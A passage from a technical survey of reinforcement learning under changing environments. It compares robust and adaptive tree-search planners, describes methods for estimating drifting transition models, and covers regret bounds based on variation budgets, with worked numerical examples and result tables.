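| Lake, 0.9 | 0.490 | 0.146 | 0.169 | 0.689 | 0.392 |
| Lake, 1 | 0.782 | 0.889 | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

According to the paper's text, ADA-MCTS beat RATS with the true model in all but one test, but the paper's table shows two exceptions, the deterministic cliff and the deterministic lake. ADA-MCTS won 16 of the 18 comparisons without knowing the new model, though many of the margins were small. On the lake at 0.4, for example, it scored 0.426 ± 0.12 and RATS scored 0.401 ± 0.16. Its lead is clear in the five cliff tests it won, but in only a few of the lake and bridge tests.

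The strongest evidence against constant pessimism comes from the deterministic worlds. With the old model, RATS earned exactly 0 on all three maps, which suggests that it never reached the goal and never fell. It was still avoiding slips that could no longer happen. On the cliff and the lake, RATS did well with the true model and plain search did well with the old one, so the failure required both an outdated model and a pessimistic planner. On the bridge, RATS earned 0 even with the true model.

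ADA-MCTS was too cautious in these worlds as well. Plain search with the old model beat it by 0.21 to 0.55 on all three deterministic maps.

In the nine tests where the ground became more slippery, the limit on randomness should have kept ADA-MCTS pessimistic throughout. Its good scores there, such as 0.778 on the cliff at 0.4, therefore support pessimism more than they undermine it. This is consistent with a further experiment in which Luo and colleagues removed the learning and kept only the risk-averse search. That version still did much better than plain search on the more slippery lake and cliff, and the full method outperformed it only when those maps were close to deterministic.

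### How long RATS takes to decide

The same paper measured how long each planner took on a laptop-class processor. The times are averages for one decision.

| Map | RATS, three moves deep | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 23.7 s | 6.7 s |
| Cliff walking | 20.1 s | 6.3 s |
| Bridge | 24.7 s | 3.7 s |

On average, ADA-MCTS needed about a quarter of the time. Luo and colleagues limited RATS to a depth of three because deeper trees took hours per decision. Keplinger and colleagues later used the same limit in NS-Gym.

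The limit on depth probably lowered RATS's scores too. The goal is six moves from the start on the standard 4 × 4 lake, so RATS's search could not reach it from there. ADA-MCTS ran up to 30,000 simulations per decision and played each one to the end of the episode. A version of RATS that stored its values would have been a fairer comparison. On a 16-cell map with four actions, that version would need at most 132 minimisations to search three moves deep, and 64 more for each extra move.

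### Mixing an old policy with a new search

An agent can also be in the opposite position, with an up-to-date simulator but an old policy. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, consider an agent that has no time to train a new policy and little time to search. Their method, PA-MCTS, runs an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search in the new simulator and combines its results with the old action values:

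$$\text{choose the action with the highest}\quad \alpha\,Q_0(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar G_t(s,a).$$

Here $Q_0$ holds the optimal action values from before the change, $\bar G_t$ holds the average returns from the new search, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The old values are precise but outdated, while the search reflects the current environment but gives noisy estimates if it has to stop early. The method aims for a good average return and does not include an adversary.

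To allow for sudden changes, Pettet and colleagues limit the total change since training instead of its speed. For every state and action, the $L_1$ distance between the old and new transition probabilities must be at most $\eta$. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, no optimal action value can then have changed by more than

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Now suppose that the search estimates every action value to within $\delta$. The mixed value of each action is then within $\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta$ of its true new value. If the best action leads the second best by $\psi$, the mix must choose it whenever

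$$\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta\le\frac{\psi}{2},$$

because the errors on two actions together cannot then exceed the lead. If the condition fails in some states, the expected loss over the whole run is still at most $2\big(\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta\big)/(1-\gamma)$.

For example, let $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, and let actions that never failed before now fail with probability 0.0005. Then $\eta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.09$. If $\psi=0.3$ and the search error can be as large as $\delta=0.2$, the search alone could choose wrongly, because $\delta$ is more than $\psi/2=0.15$. The mix is certain to choose correctly if $\alpha$ is at least about 0.45. With $\alpha=0.5$, the loss over the whole run is at most 2.9, on a scale where values lie between −10 and 10.

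The guarantee covers only tiny changes. Even with $\alpha=1$, this example allows a failure probability of at most about 0.0008. In one of the paper's tests, an agent on a frozen lake goes from never slipping to moving as intended with probability 1/3, so $\eta=1.33$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives $\varepsilon=13{,}200$, although values on that lake lie between 0 and 1. Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose.

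The theorems also do not explain why mixing should help. The quantity $\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta$ is a weighted average, so it is smallest when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, and the best guarantee always comes from using only the more accurate source. In practice, a mix can do better than either source alone because their errors differ. Suppose three actions are worth 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. The old policy estimates these values as 0.60, 0.65 and 0.40, and the search estimates them as 0.60, 0.40 and 0.65. Each source alone picks a wrong action, but an equal mix gives 0.60, 0.525 and 0.525 and picks the right one.

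Another result in the full paper is wrong. The agent cannot observe the new lead $\psi$, so Pettet and colleagues bound it using the old lead $\psi_0$. Their argument requires a lower limit, but they use the upper limit $\psi_0+2\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=1$, the resulting condition is $\varepsilon\le\psi_0/2+\varepsilon$, which always holds and so implies that the old policy remains optimal after any change. The correct lower limit is $\psi_0-2\varepsilon$. When this is positive, the old best action is still the best, so the agent does not need to search. Pettet and colleagues left this result out of the three-page version published at AAMAS.

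### How the mix performed

The experiments cover cart-pole balancing, a 3 × 3 frozen lake, cliff walking and a lunar lander. The old policy was trained with double deep Q-learning in the original environment. AlphaZero also searched the new simulator, but with a network trained before the change.

| Task after the change | Old policy | Plain search | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, gravity 9.8 to 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
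| Cart-pole, gravity 9.8 to 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Cart-pole, pole mass 0.1 to 1.2 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Lake, success 1 to 0.633 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Lake, success 1 to 0.333 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff, slip 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Lander, wind 0 to 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

The best evidence for mixing the old policy with search is the test with a gravity of 50, where the old policy was almost useless and plain search was mediocre, but the two together reached the maximum score of 2,500. In the changed cliff and lander tests, PA-MCTS only matched the better of its two components, so its advantage there was selecting the better one. AlphaZero beat PA-MCTS at pole masses of 1.2 and 1.3 kg.

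To choose $\alpha$, the agent tries several values in the new simulator with short searches. On the cart-pole task, 25 search iterations gave nearly the same $\alpha$ as 100. PA-MCTS with 100 iterations took 49 seconds, including the time to choose $\alpha$. Retraining took 430 seconds for the deep Q-network and almost nine hours for AlphaZero. Retraining only has to be done once, though, while the agent has to search again at every decision.

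Pettet and colleagues also ran tests in which the simulator used a noisy estimate of the new gravity. PA-MCTS still beat AlphaZero in most of them, so the method can still work when the simulator is slightly wrong.

The lake also shows how much an agent can lose by not planning for bad luck. The start is in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, with holes to the right of the start and in the bottom left corner. The agent can only slip sideways from the direction it aims, so it can never fall in if it always aims away from a neighbouring hole. From the start, for example, it aims at the left wall until a slip carries it down. When each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.633, this policy takes about 40 moves on average to reach the goal. Given enough time, it succeeds in every run, while PA-MCTS scored only 0.59.

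### Carrying limits from one task to the next

An agent that has solved several similar tasks can use its old values in a different way, as limits on what an action could be worth in a new one. Zhang and Lan (2025), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks*, call their method LiZero. For a past task $i$, it calculates the ceiling

$$U_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)+\frac{d_i}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N_i(s,a)}} .$$

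Here $Q_i$ is the value learned in the past task from $N_i$ samples, $d_i$ is the distance between the two tasks, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the ceiling is wrong. The distance is the change in rewards plus $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in transitions. LiZero takes the lowest ceiling from all past tasks. During search, it replaces an action's UCT score with this ceiling whenever the ceiling is lower.

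Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, an action was worth 4 in an old task after 1,000 samples, and the distance between the tasks is 0.1. The upper bound on the action's value in the new task is then 4 + 1 + 0.86 = 5.86, so the search can ignore it as long as another action scores higher. Without the old task, the upper bound would be 10, the largest possible return. LiZero uses the limit on change to calculate how good an action could become, so that it spends less time on poor actions, whereas a worst-case planner uses such a limit to calculate how bad an action could become.

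The ceiling is unsafe when a change affects only a small part of the map, because $d_i$ is an average over all states and actions. A 25 × 25 grid with four actions has 2,500 state-action pairs. Suppose a locked door is now open and leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step. Only one pair has changed, so the average $L_1$ change in transitions is 2/2,500 = 0.0008, which raises the ceiling by only 0.07. If going through the door had a value of 0 in the old task, the search will assign it a value near 0, although its value is now 9. Using the largest change instead of the average would be safe, but it would raise the ceiling by 180 and make it useless. The proof also assumes that the agent takes the same actions in both tasks, which Zhang and Lan call a strong assumption.

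Their experiments did not include such local changes. They used ten tasks on a 25 × 25 grid, with random slip probabilities, random rewards between 0 and 0.1, and goals worth between 0.9 and 1. LiZero reached 60% to 80% of the optimal reward three to four times faster than the competing methods. Over the first half of training, its best version earned a total of 58.98 across the ten tasks, compared with 47.73 for the strongest competing method.

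Reusing old results without accounting for the distance between tasks hurt performance. A search that kept building on its old tree scored 4.87 on the second task but only 2.96 on the tenth, while one that started from scratch each time stayed between about 4.2 and 4.5.

### What a worst-case planner can reply

One could argue in defense of worst-case planning that a sudden change breaks the drift assumption, so the tests against RATS don't measure how well it plans when that assumption holds. In these tests, as in the single-change tests of NS-Gym, RATS either planned from an outdated snapshot or had no later drift to guard against.

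A single drift bound cannot describe a jump well. On the lake, a change from 0.7 to 0.4 moves 0.3 of the probability by two cells, a Wasserstein distance of 0.6 cells. RATS allows for this jump only if $L_p$ is at least 0.6, but it then also plans for another jump of that size at every later step. Two steps ahead, the allowed drift is at least 1.2 cells, enough to raise the chance of slipping into a hole beside the agent from 0.3 to 0.9.

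The planner could instead use separate limits for the jump and the drift. If the old model is within $J$ of the current one, the triangle inequality gives

$$W_1(p_k,p_{\text{old}})\le J+k\,L_p .$$

The uncertainty set then has radius $J$ even for the present move. As the agent collects data, it can update its model and reduce $J$ in the states it has visited, while still allowing for future drift. This would address much of the objection to constant pessimism without assuming the environment has stopped changing.

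ADA-MCTS and PA-MCTS plan as if current conditions will last, and more data about the present cannot correct that assumption. On the icing bridge, the snapshot planner had an accurate new model at every step but still chose wrongly because it treated the current ice as permanent.

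## Estimating the current model from old data

A planner that guards against drift needs a snapshot model and a drift bound, and Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the agent has both. A robot has neither if it must learn how slippery an icy bridge is by crossing it. On each crossing, the robot learns only about the ice at that moment, so its data may already be out of date when it uses them.

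### How many old observations to use

Suppose the chance of a slip changes by at most $\rho$ per step, and the robot makes one move per step and records whether it slipped. It estimates the current chance by the share of slips in its last $n$ moves. Sampling noise gives this share a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Drift adds a second error. A move made $i$ steps ago had a slip probability within $i\rho$ of the current one, and the average age of the data is about $n/2$, so drift can shift the estimate by up to about $n\rho/2$. The total is

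$$E(n)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}+\frac{n\rho}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of observations and the error that remains:

$$n^*=(2\rho)^{-2/3},\qquad E(n^*)=\tfrac34\,(2\rho)^{1/3}.$$

For $\rho=0.001$, the robot should average its last 63 moves. The sampling error is then 0.063 and the drift error 0.031, for a total of 0.094. The total would be 0.16 with ten moves and 0.52 with a thousand. More data cannot reduce the error below 0.094. This minimum is proportional to the cube root of $\rho$, so the drift has to be eight times slower to halve it.

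The same trade-off applies to whole distributions. Mazzetto (2024) explains in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* that if a distribution over $k$ outcomes moves by at most $\Delta$ per step in total variation, the last $(k/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ samples give an error of order $(k\Delta)^{1/3}$. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order for every drifting sequence.

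These figures assume a fresh observation at every step, which is optimistic for an MDP. A map with 48 cells and four actions has 192 state-action pairs. If the robot tries each pair equally often, a pair's slip probability can drift by 0.192 between observations. The formula then gives a best window of two observations and an error of about 0.55, which is worse than always guessing one half. The robot can do better only if it knows that many pairs share the same slip probability and pools their data.

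### Discounting data by age

A window gives its oldest observation full weight and the one before it none. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, derive better weights. They study a decision maker who sees one sample per period from a drifting distribution and has to prepare for the next period. In their main case, the distribution that produced a sample of age $i$ lies within Wasserstein distance $i\rho$ of the next period's distribution. These bounds form the planner's cone of possible models, but backwards in time. They also allow the bound to grow more slowly, such as $\sqrt i\,\rho$, which suits quantities that drift randomly rather than steadily in one direction.

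The decision maker puts a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the weighted data and plans for the worst distribution inside it. The weights $w_i$ affect the guarantee through two quantities, the effective sample size $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ and the weighted drift $\sum_i w_i\,i\rho$. Under steady drift measured in $W_1$, the best weights fall in a straight line with age:

$$w_i\;\propto\;\max\big(0,\;\varepsilon/\rho-i\big).$$

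With $\varepsilon/\rho=4$, the last three samples get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the decision maker ignores everything older. For the slip probability, triangular weights over the last 91 moves reduce the total error from 0.094 to about 0.091. Most of the benefit therefore comes from discarding old data at roughly the right age rather than from the exact weights.

Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann also bound the radius needed for a given level of confidence. When drift is fast, the best choice is to use only the latest sample, and the radius is $\rho$ plus a constant. At moderate drift, the radius grows no faster than $\rho^{1/3}$. At very slow drift, it still scales roughly as $\rho^{1/3}$ if the data have one or two dimensions. If they have $m > 2$ dimensions, it scales as $\rho^{2/(3m)}$, so in six dimensions drift would have to be 512 times slower to halve the bound.

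Their experiments use a newsvendor, who must order stock before knowing the demand. Each item short costs 3 to 9, and each item left over costs 1. In each of 3,000 simulations, the newsvendor had 100 past demands from customers whose preferences drifted at random. When drift was slow, a plain average of all the data gave the lowest cost. When drift was moderate or faster, the weighted robust method did best. With ten products, its cost was about 11% lower at medium drift and 15% lower at the fastest drift than the cost of exponential smoothing, a standard way to discount old data.

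The theory assumes that the drift rate is known, but in the experiments Keehan and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ by trying many values on past orders and keeping those with the lowest cost. The results are good evidence that the method makes good decisions, but the experiments do not test whether the ball contains the true distribution as often as it should. The theory also assumes independent samples, whereas a robot's earlier outcomes affect which states it visits and when.

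### Adding the error to the growing set

Once the robot has a radius $\varepsilon$ for its estimate $\hat p$, the planner can add $\varepsilon$ to the radius of the growing set, in the same way as the allowance $J$ for a sudden jump. The ball around $\hat p$ at depth $k$ then has radius $\varepsilon+kL_p$.

When drift is slow, $\varepsilon$ matters far more than the widening. Suppose one slip probability applies to the whole bridge, it can change by 0.001 per step, and the required confidence is 95%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations, limits the sampling error in the harmful direction to $1.22/\sqrt n$. The best window is then 114 moves, which gives a radius of 0.17, equal to the maximum drift over 170 steps. If the estimate is 0.05, a planner that treated it as exact would put the worst-case chance of surviving ten moves at 0.57. With the radius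 included, that chance is 0.08. Drift adds at most 0.009 to the slip probability over those ten moves, so the uncertainty set is effectively fixed.

With exact snapshots, each new cone lies inside the old one, so the worst-case value of continuing a plan can't fall when the planner replans. Estimation removes this guarantee, because a new estimate can by chance be less accurate than the last, and part of its cone may lie outside the old one. The planner can restore the guarantee by keeping only the models in both cones, but it then depends on both estimates being within their stated error.

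### Fitting the whole history at once

Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use the drift limit itself to decide how much old data should count. They look for the sequence of past models that makes the agent's observed path most likely, provided that no transition probability changes by more than $\rho$ per step:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\prod_{t}\tilde p_t(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\tilde p_{t+1}(s'\mid s,a)-\tilde p_t(s'\mid s,a)|\le\rho .$$

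This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably. If $\rho=0$, the estimated probability of each outcome is the fraction of times it occurred. If a robot keeps its footing on one move and slips on the next, and $\rho=0.1$, the maximum-likelihood estimates of the slip probability are 0.45 for the first move and 0.55 for the second.

The most likely model can be badly overconfident. With $\rho=0.01$, a probability can drift to any value in 100 steps. If the robot has not tried a plank for that long and the plank then holds once, the most likely model sets the chance of a slip there to zero. Ornik and Topcu therefore add a measure of uncertainty, based on how far one more observation could move the estimate and how far apart equally likely estimates are.

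A worst-case planner can't use this measure as its radius because, in an unchanging environment, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. After 99 visits the measure is at most 0.014, but the standard deviation of the estimate can be 0.05. Ornik and Topcu use the measure for the opposite purpose, as a bonus that attracts the agent to actions it knows little about. In a two-state task where a risky action was sometimes the better one, an agent without the bonus eventually stopped trying that action and earned 1.00 per step. With the bonus it earned 1.15, close to the 1.20 possible with perfect knowledge. With a larger bonus it explored too much and earned 0.88.

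Their simulations compare the fitted model with a plain count of all past outcomes. The table shows errors in the estimated probabilities, averaged over time. For the wind test, the error at each step is the largest error across the possible directions.

| Test | Drift limit | Fitted model | Plain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, actions gradually swap effects | Correct | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Patrol, swap twice as fast | Too low | 0.06 | 0.12 |
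| Patrol, sudden swap | Too low | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Two states, periodic change | Correct | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Balloon in a turning wind | Sometimes too low | 0.21 | 0.40 |

In the gradual patrol test, an agent planning with the fitted model reached 38 target walls in 200 steps, while one using the plain count reached 18.

An estimate that counts all past data equally is a weak baseline when the model changes over time. In the periodic test, Ornik and Topcu also tried a sliding window, which reduced the error from 0.28 to 0.14. They suggest a memory of $1/\rho$ steps, about 200 here, but by the trade-off above, a window of 20 to 30 would be better. A shorter window would probably have come closer to the fitted model's error of 0.06.

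### Old data in learned models of machines

For machines with continuous states, the learned model is usually a function that predicts the next state. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, analyse this case with Gaussian processes, which give each prediction an error bar. The error bar assumes that the function never changes. A robot whose motors have weakened can therefore have plenty of old data, a narrow error bar and a wrong prediction. Their corrected bound adds a term for the drift within the stored data:

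$$\text{prediction error}\;\le\;\beta\,\sigma+\xi\sum_{\text{stored episodes}}\|f_{s+1}-f_s\| .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual error bar, $f_s$ is the true dynamics in episode $s$, and $\beta$ and $\xi$ are factors that depend on how much data the agent keeps. To limit the second term, the agent either discards all its data at regular intervals or keeps only the data from a sliding window of recent episodes. Iten and colleagues prove regret guarantees for both methods.

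The experimenters weakened the motors of simulated robots over many episodes. Before the change, both methods performed about as well as a version that kept all its data. Afterwards, that version lost much more reward than they did, relative to the best policy for the current motors. The experimenters repeated the test on a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park. At full throttle it could slide into place, but from episode 14 they gradually reduced the throttle. After 30 episodes, the car could park if it periodically cleared its memory, but not if it kept all its data.

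Iten and colleagues also periodically moved the simulated robots' neural networks part of the way back to random weights, so discarding data may not explain the whole gain. They set the memory length by hand, from 20 episodes for a pendulum to 1,200 for a walking robot. Like Ornik and Topcu, they use uncertainty to encourage exploration, so their agent seeks out the poorly known situations that a worst-case planner would avoid.

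### Where a drift rate can come from

The robot can estimate the current model without knowing the drift rate. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) shows how to choose the window from the data, and Mazzetto extends the idea to distributions whose set of outcomes can change. Mazzetto's algorithm keeps doubling the window until the new estimate differs from the earlier ones by more than sampling noise can explain. Without a value for $\varepsilon$, the robot gets a $\hat p$ nearly as accurate as if the drift had been known, but the size of the remaining error still depends on the unknown drift.

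Data cannot supply the missing limit, because a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere and an unsampled stretch may be steeper than any sampled one. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes that an upper bound therefore cannot be estimated unless every point has been sampled, although a lower confidence bound is feasible. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) similarly studies a rule that computes the smallest constant consistent with the data. Neither work is about drift, but the problem is worse when the input is time, because the planner needs a limit for the future and has samples only from the past.

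Even past drift is hard to measure. The robot could look for a steady drift of 0.001 per step in a slip probability near one half by comparing its last 126 moves with the 126 before them. The expected difference in slip frequency is 0.126, only two standard deviations of the noise. A brief burst of much faster change would barely affect these averages.

The limit has to come from knowledge of what causes the change. Ornik and Topcu suggest studying causes such as wind and temperature beforehand. Heat flow limits how fast ice can form, and an engine's maximum fuel burn rate limits how fast a vehicle's mass can fall. The definition of the reward sometimes determines $L_r$. If the designer awards +1 for reaching the goal, that reward does not drift, so $L_r=0$. If the reward depends on the price of electricity, a contract may cap how fast the price can rise.

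Where no such limit exists, past measurements can support a weaker claim. Suppose a bridge has measurements from 19 winters, and each of those winters and the next one is equally likely to have the fastest icing. The next winter then has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking the record. Using the record as $L_p$ gives a guarantee that holds with probability 95%, provided that the measurements were accurate and the climate has not changed. The planner cannot tell from the same 19 measurements whether the climate has changed.

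### When the rate is wrong

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of a fall on the bridge is 0 now and can rise by up to 0.02 per step. The worst-case chance of surviving ten moves is then 0.31. The table shows what the robot computes if it assumes a different rate.

| Assumed rise per step | Computed worst-case survival | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
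| 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

With the low rate, the robot chooses a bridge that may be worse than a detour that succeeds with probability 0.45. With the high rate, the computed value is still a valid lower bound, but the robot chooses a detour that succeeds with probability 0.1 over a bridge that is at least three times as likely to succeed.

A rate that is slightly too low does not make the guarantee worthless. Let the true limit be $L'$ instead of $L_p$, and let $K$ be the steepness of the planner's worst-case values. For simplicity, assume that rewards neither drift nor depend on the next state. At depth $k$, the true model can lie at most $k(L'-L_p)$ outside the planner's ball, which lowers the value there by at most $\gamma Kk(L'-L_p)$. Discounting and adding these losses shows that the plan's true value is below the computed one by at most

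$$\frac{\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,K\,(L'-L_p).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 81. If values differ by at most 0.1 per cell and the true drift exceeds the limit by 0.01 cells per step, the guarantee is too high by at most 0.081. Where a goal is next to a hole, $K$ is large and the correction can be larger than the value itself.

A wrong rate harms the estimate $\hat p$ less than it harms the guarantee. If the robot assumes $\rho=0.001$ but the truth is 0.004, its window of 63 moves gives an error of up to 0.19, while the best window would give 0.15. But the robot calculates its error as only 0.094. This fits Ornik and Topcu's results, where a limit that was too low still gave a more accurate estimate than the plain count. In the wind test, limits of 0.03 and 0.05 gave the same error of 0.21, although only the larger one covered the true drift. Those tests measured accuracy, so they don't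 show that a worst-case value computed with the lower limit would have held.

The robot can use data to check whether its assumed limit is too low, but not to confirm that the limit is high enough. The check is also slow. If the robot assumes a limit of 0.001 per move and the true rate is 0.002, comparing two windows again takes about 250 moves to reveal the excess at two standard deviations, and by then the slip probability may have risen by 0.5.

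## Budgets on total change and the regret of learners

A drift bound limits how fast the environment can change. The other main approach limits the total change over a whole run, however it is spread over time. It is common in research on agents that start without a model and have to learn while their environment changes. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define two variation budgets for a run of $T$ steps:

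$$B_r=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}|r_{t+1}(s,a)-r_t(s,a)|,\qquad B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\|p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1 .$$

At each step, the budgets count only the state and action that change most. Below, $B$ stands for $B_r+B_p$.

Cheung and colleagues judge a learner by its dynamic regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that always follows the best policy for the current environment:

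$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\rho_t^*-\mathbb E[r_t(s_t,a_t)]\big).$$

Here $\rho_t^*$ is the best undiscounted long-run average reward in the snapshot at step $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The benchmark treats each snapshot as permanent, so a plan that anticipates changes can beat it. Cheung and colleagues prove that this advantage is at most of order $\sqrt{BT}$ when the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other is bounded.

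### One jump and endless drift

Suppose the chance of a slip on a bridge is 0 for the first 500 steps, then jumps to 0.5 and stays there. The jump uses a transition budget of 1, however long the run lasts. A drift bound covers the jump only if it allows the slip probability to change by 0.5 in a single step.

On a second bridge, the chance of a slip rises by 0.01 per step from 0 to 0.5, falls back at the same rate, and repeats this cycle forever. A drift bound of 0.01 per step covers every future step. But each step adds 0.02 to the total change counted against the budget, so a budget of 1 lasts only 50 steps, and a million steps need a budget of 20,000.

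The two limits also measure distance differently. If the closest states on a map are one cell apart, a Wasserstein drift of $L_p$ cells per step uses at most $2L_p$ of the budget per step. No such bound holds in continuous space, where even a one-millimetre shift in where a glider ends up can use 2, the most that one step can use.

A budget on total change does not specify the pattern of that change. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner may be able to track smooth drift but not an oscillation with similar total change, because the learner's value estimates go out of date between updates.

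### Changing rewards on a fixed map

Early work on regret in MDPs let only the rewards change. In *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004), an adversary may change the reward function at every step, but the transition probabilities stay fixed. After each step the agent learns the whole reward function, including for states it did not visit. The regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of actions and with a measure of how long the starting state affects the process, but it does not depend on the number of states. The journal version, *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009), also lets the rewards change while the transitions stay fixed.

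These bounds compare the agent with the best single stationary policy in hindsight, which can be a low standard. If one lever gives a reward of 1 per step only in the first half of the run, and another only in the second half, any fixed choice collects $T/2$. An agent that also collects $T/2$ has no regret by this measure, but its dynamic regret is $T/2$.

Even-Dar and colleagues also show that the problem becomes computationally hard if the dynamics change. Two later papers allow such changes under further conditions. *Online learning in Markov decision processes with arbitrarily changing rewards and transitions* (Yu and Mannor, 2009) combines online learning with robust control, and its regret guarantee depends critically on the range of uncertainty in the transitions. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori,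 Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) proves regret of order $\sqrt T$ against any policy in a chosen comparison class, provided that the effect of the starting state always fades quickly.

Assuming fixed transitions is still useful where routes stay the same but demand shifts, as in logistics. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Pham and Dam, 2026) uses the known transitions to decide which values a planner should update first after a reward changes.

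### Sliding windows and restarts

To compete with the best policy at each moment, a learner has to forget old data. It can use a sliding window, or restart from scratch every $n$ steps. In an unchanging environment, a good learner's regret over $n$ steps is of order $\sqrt n$, so $T/n$ restarts cost about $T/\sqrt n$ in total. Changes within a stretch make the data misleading for up to $n$ steps, which adds about $nB$ over the run. The sum is

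$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+nB,$$

and $n=(T/B)^{2/3}$ brings it down to order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This is the same trade-off as in choosing a window for estimating a slip probability, and Keehan and colleagues note that their exponents match the optimal ones for regret and restarting over a wide range of drift rates.

Besbes and colleagues established this rate in 2014 for bandits, which have only one state. For MDPs that change only at isolated moments, Gajane and colleagues proved in 2018 that a sliding-window algorithm has regret of order $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of stretches without change.

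### Why Cheung and colleagues widen their confidence sets

When an MDP changes continually, averaging over past data can make a state seem much harder to reach than it ever is, a problem that bandits do not have. Cheung and colleagues construct an example that works like two rooms with two switches each. In each room, one switch moves the agent to the other room and the other does nothing, and the switches swap roles every 100 steps. For 400 steps, the agent almost always presses the switch that currently does nothing. By the end, one switch in the first room has worked once in 101 presses and the other has failed all 99 times. Based on these averages, reaching the second room would take 101 tries on average, but at every moment one press of the right switch is enough. The three swaps require a total-change budget of only 6.

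The learner is optimistic. It puts a confidence set around its estimates and plans with the most favourable model in the set, so it either earns a high reward or finds out that the model is wrong. In the two rooms, however, the other room is far away even in the most favourable model. For a window of $W$ steps, every model in the set has a diameter of at least order $\sqrt{W/\log W}$. The diameter is the expected number of steps to get between the two states that are farthest apart, using the best policy for the trip. Regret bounds for optimistic learners grow with the diameter.

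To solve this, Cheung and colleagues add an extra margin $\eta$ to the radius of the confidence set for transitions. The proof then considers two cases. If the widened set contains the model at the start of a planning period, the optimistic plan is based on a reasonable diameter. If it does not, the environment must have changed by more than $\eta$ within the window, and the budget limits how often that can happen. The margin itself adds regret of order $D_{\max}\eta T$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest diameter of any snapshot. With the best window and margin, the dynamic regret is at most of order

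$$D_{\max}\,(B+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. This assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent can get from any state to any other in every snapshot. A second algorithm treats the window and the margin as choices in a bandit problem, and achieves the same rate without knowing the budgets.

The widened set resembles the ball of radius $\varepsilon+kL_p$ that a worst-case planner draws around an estimated model, but the optimistic learner plans for the best model in its set instead of the worst.

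### Learning without a known budget

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, improve the rate with MASTER, a method that can be built on many ordinary learning algorithms. MASTER schedules several copies of the algorithm for different lengths of time. At each step it follows the copy with the shortest schedule and pauses the rest. It restarts everything if a copy earns clearly more than the earlier optimistic estimates allowed, because some option must have improved, or if the average reward falls clearly below those estimates.

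For bandits and for MDPs with episodes of fixed length, the dynamic regret is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{NT},\;B^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\},$$

and MASTER needs to know neither $N$ nor $B$. With one jump of size 1 in a million rounds, the first expression is about 1,400 and the second 11,000. If the environment drifts at every step, $N=T$ and only the second is of any use.

In a continuing MDP without episodes, MASTER needs $D_{\max}$ as an input to achieve this rate. Without it, MASTER needs $N$ or $B$ as an input, or its regret bound has an extra term of order $T^{3/4}$. The table omits all factors other than $N$, $B$ and $T$.

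| Method | Task | Must know | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window (Gajane and colleagues) | Continuing | $N$ | $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
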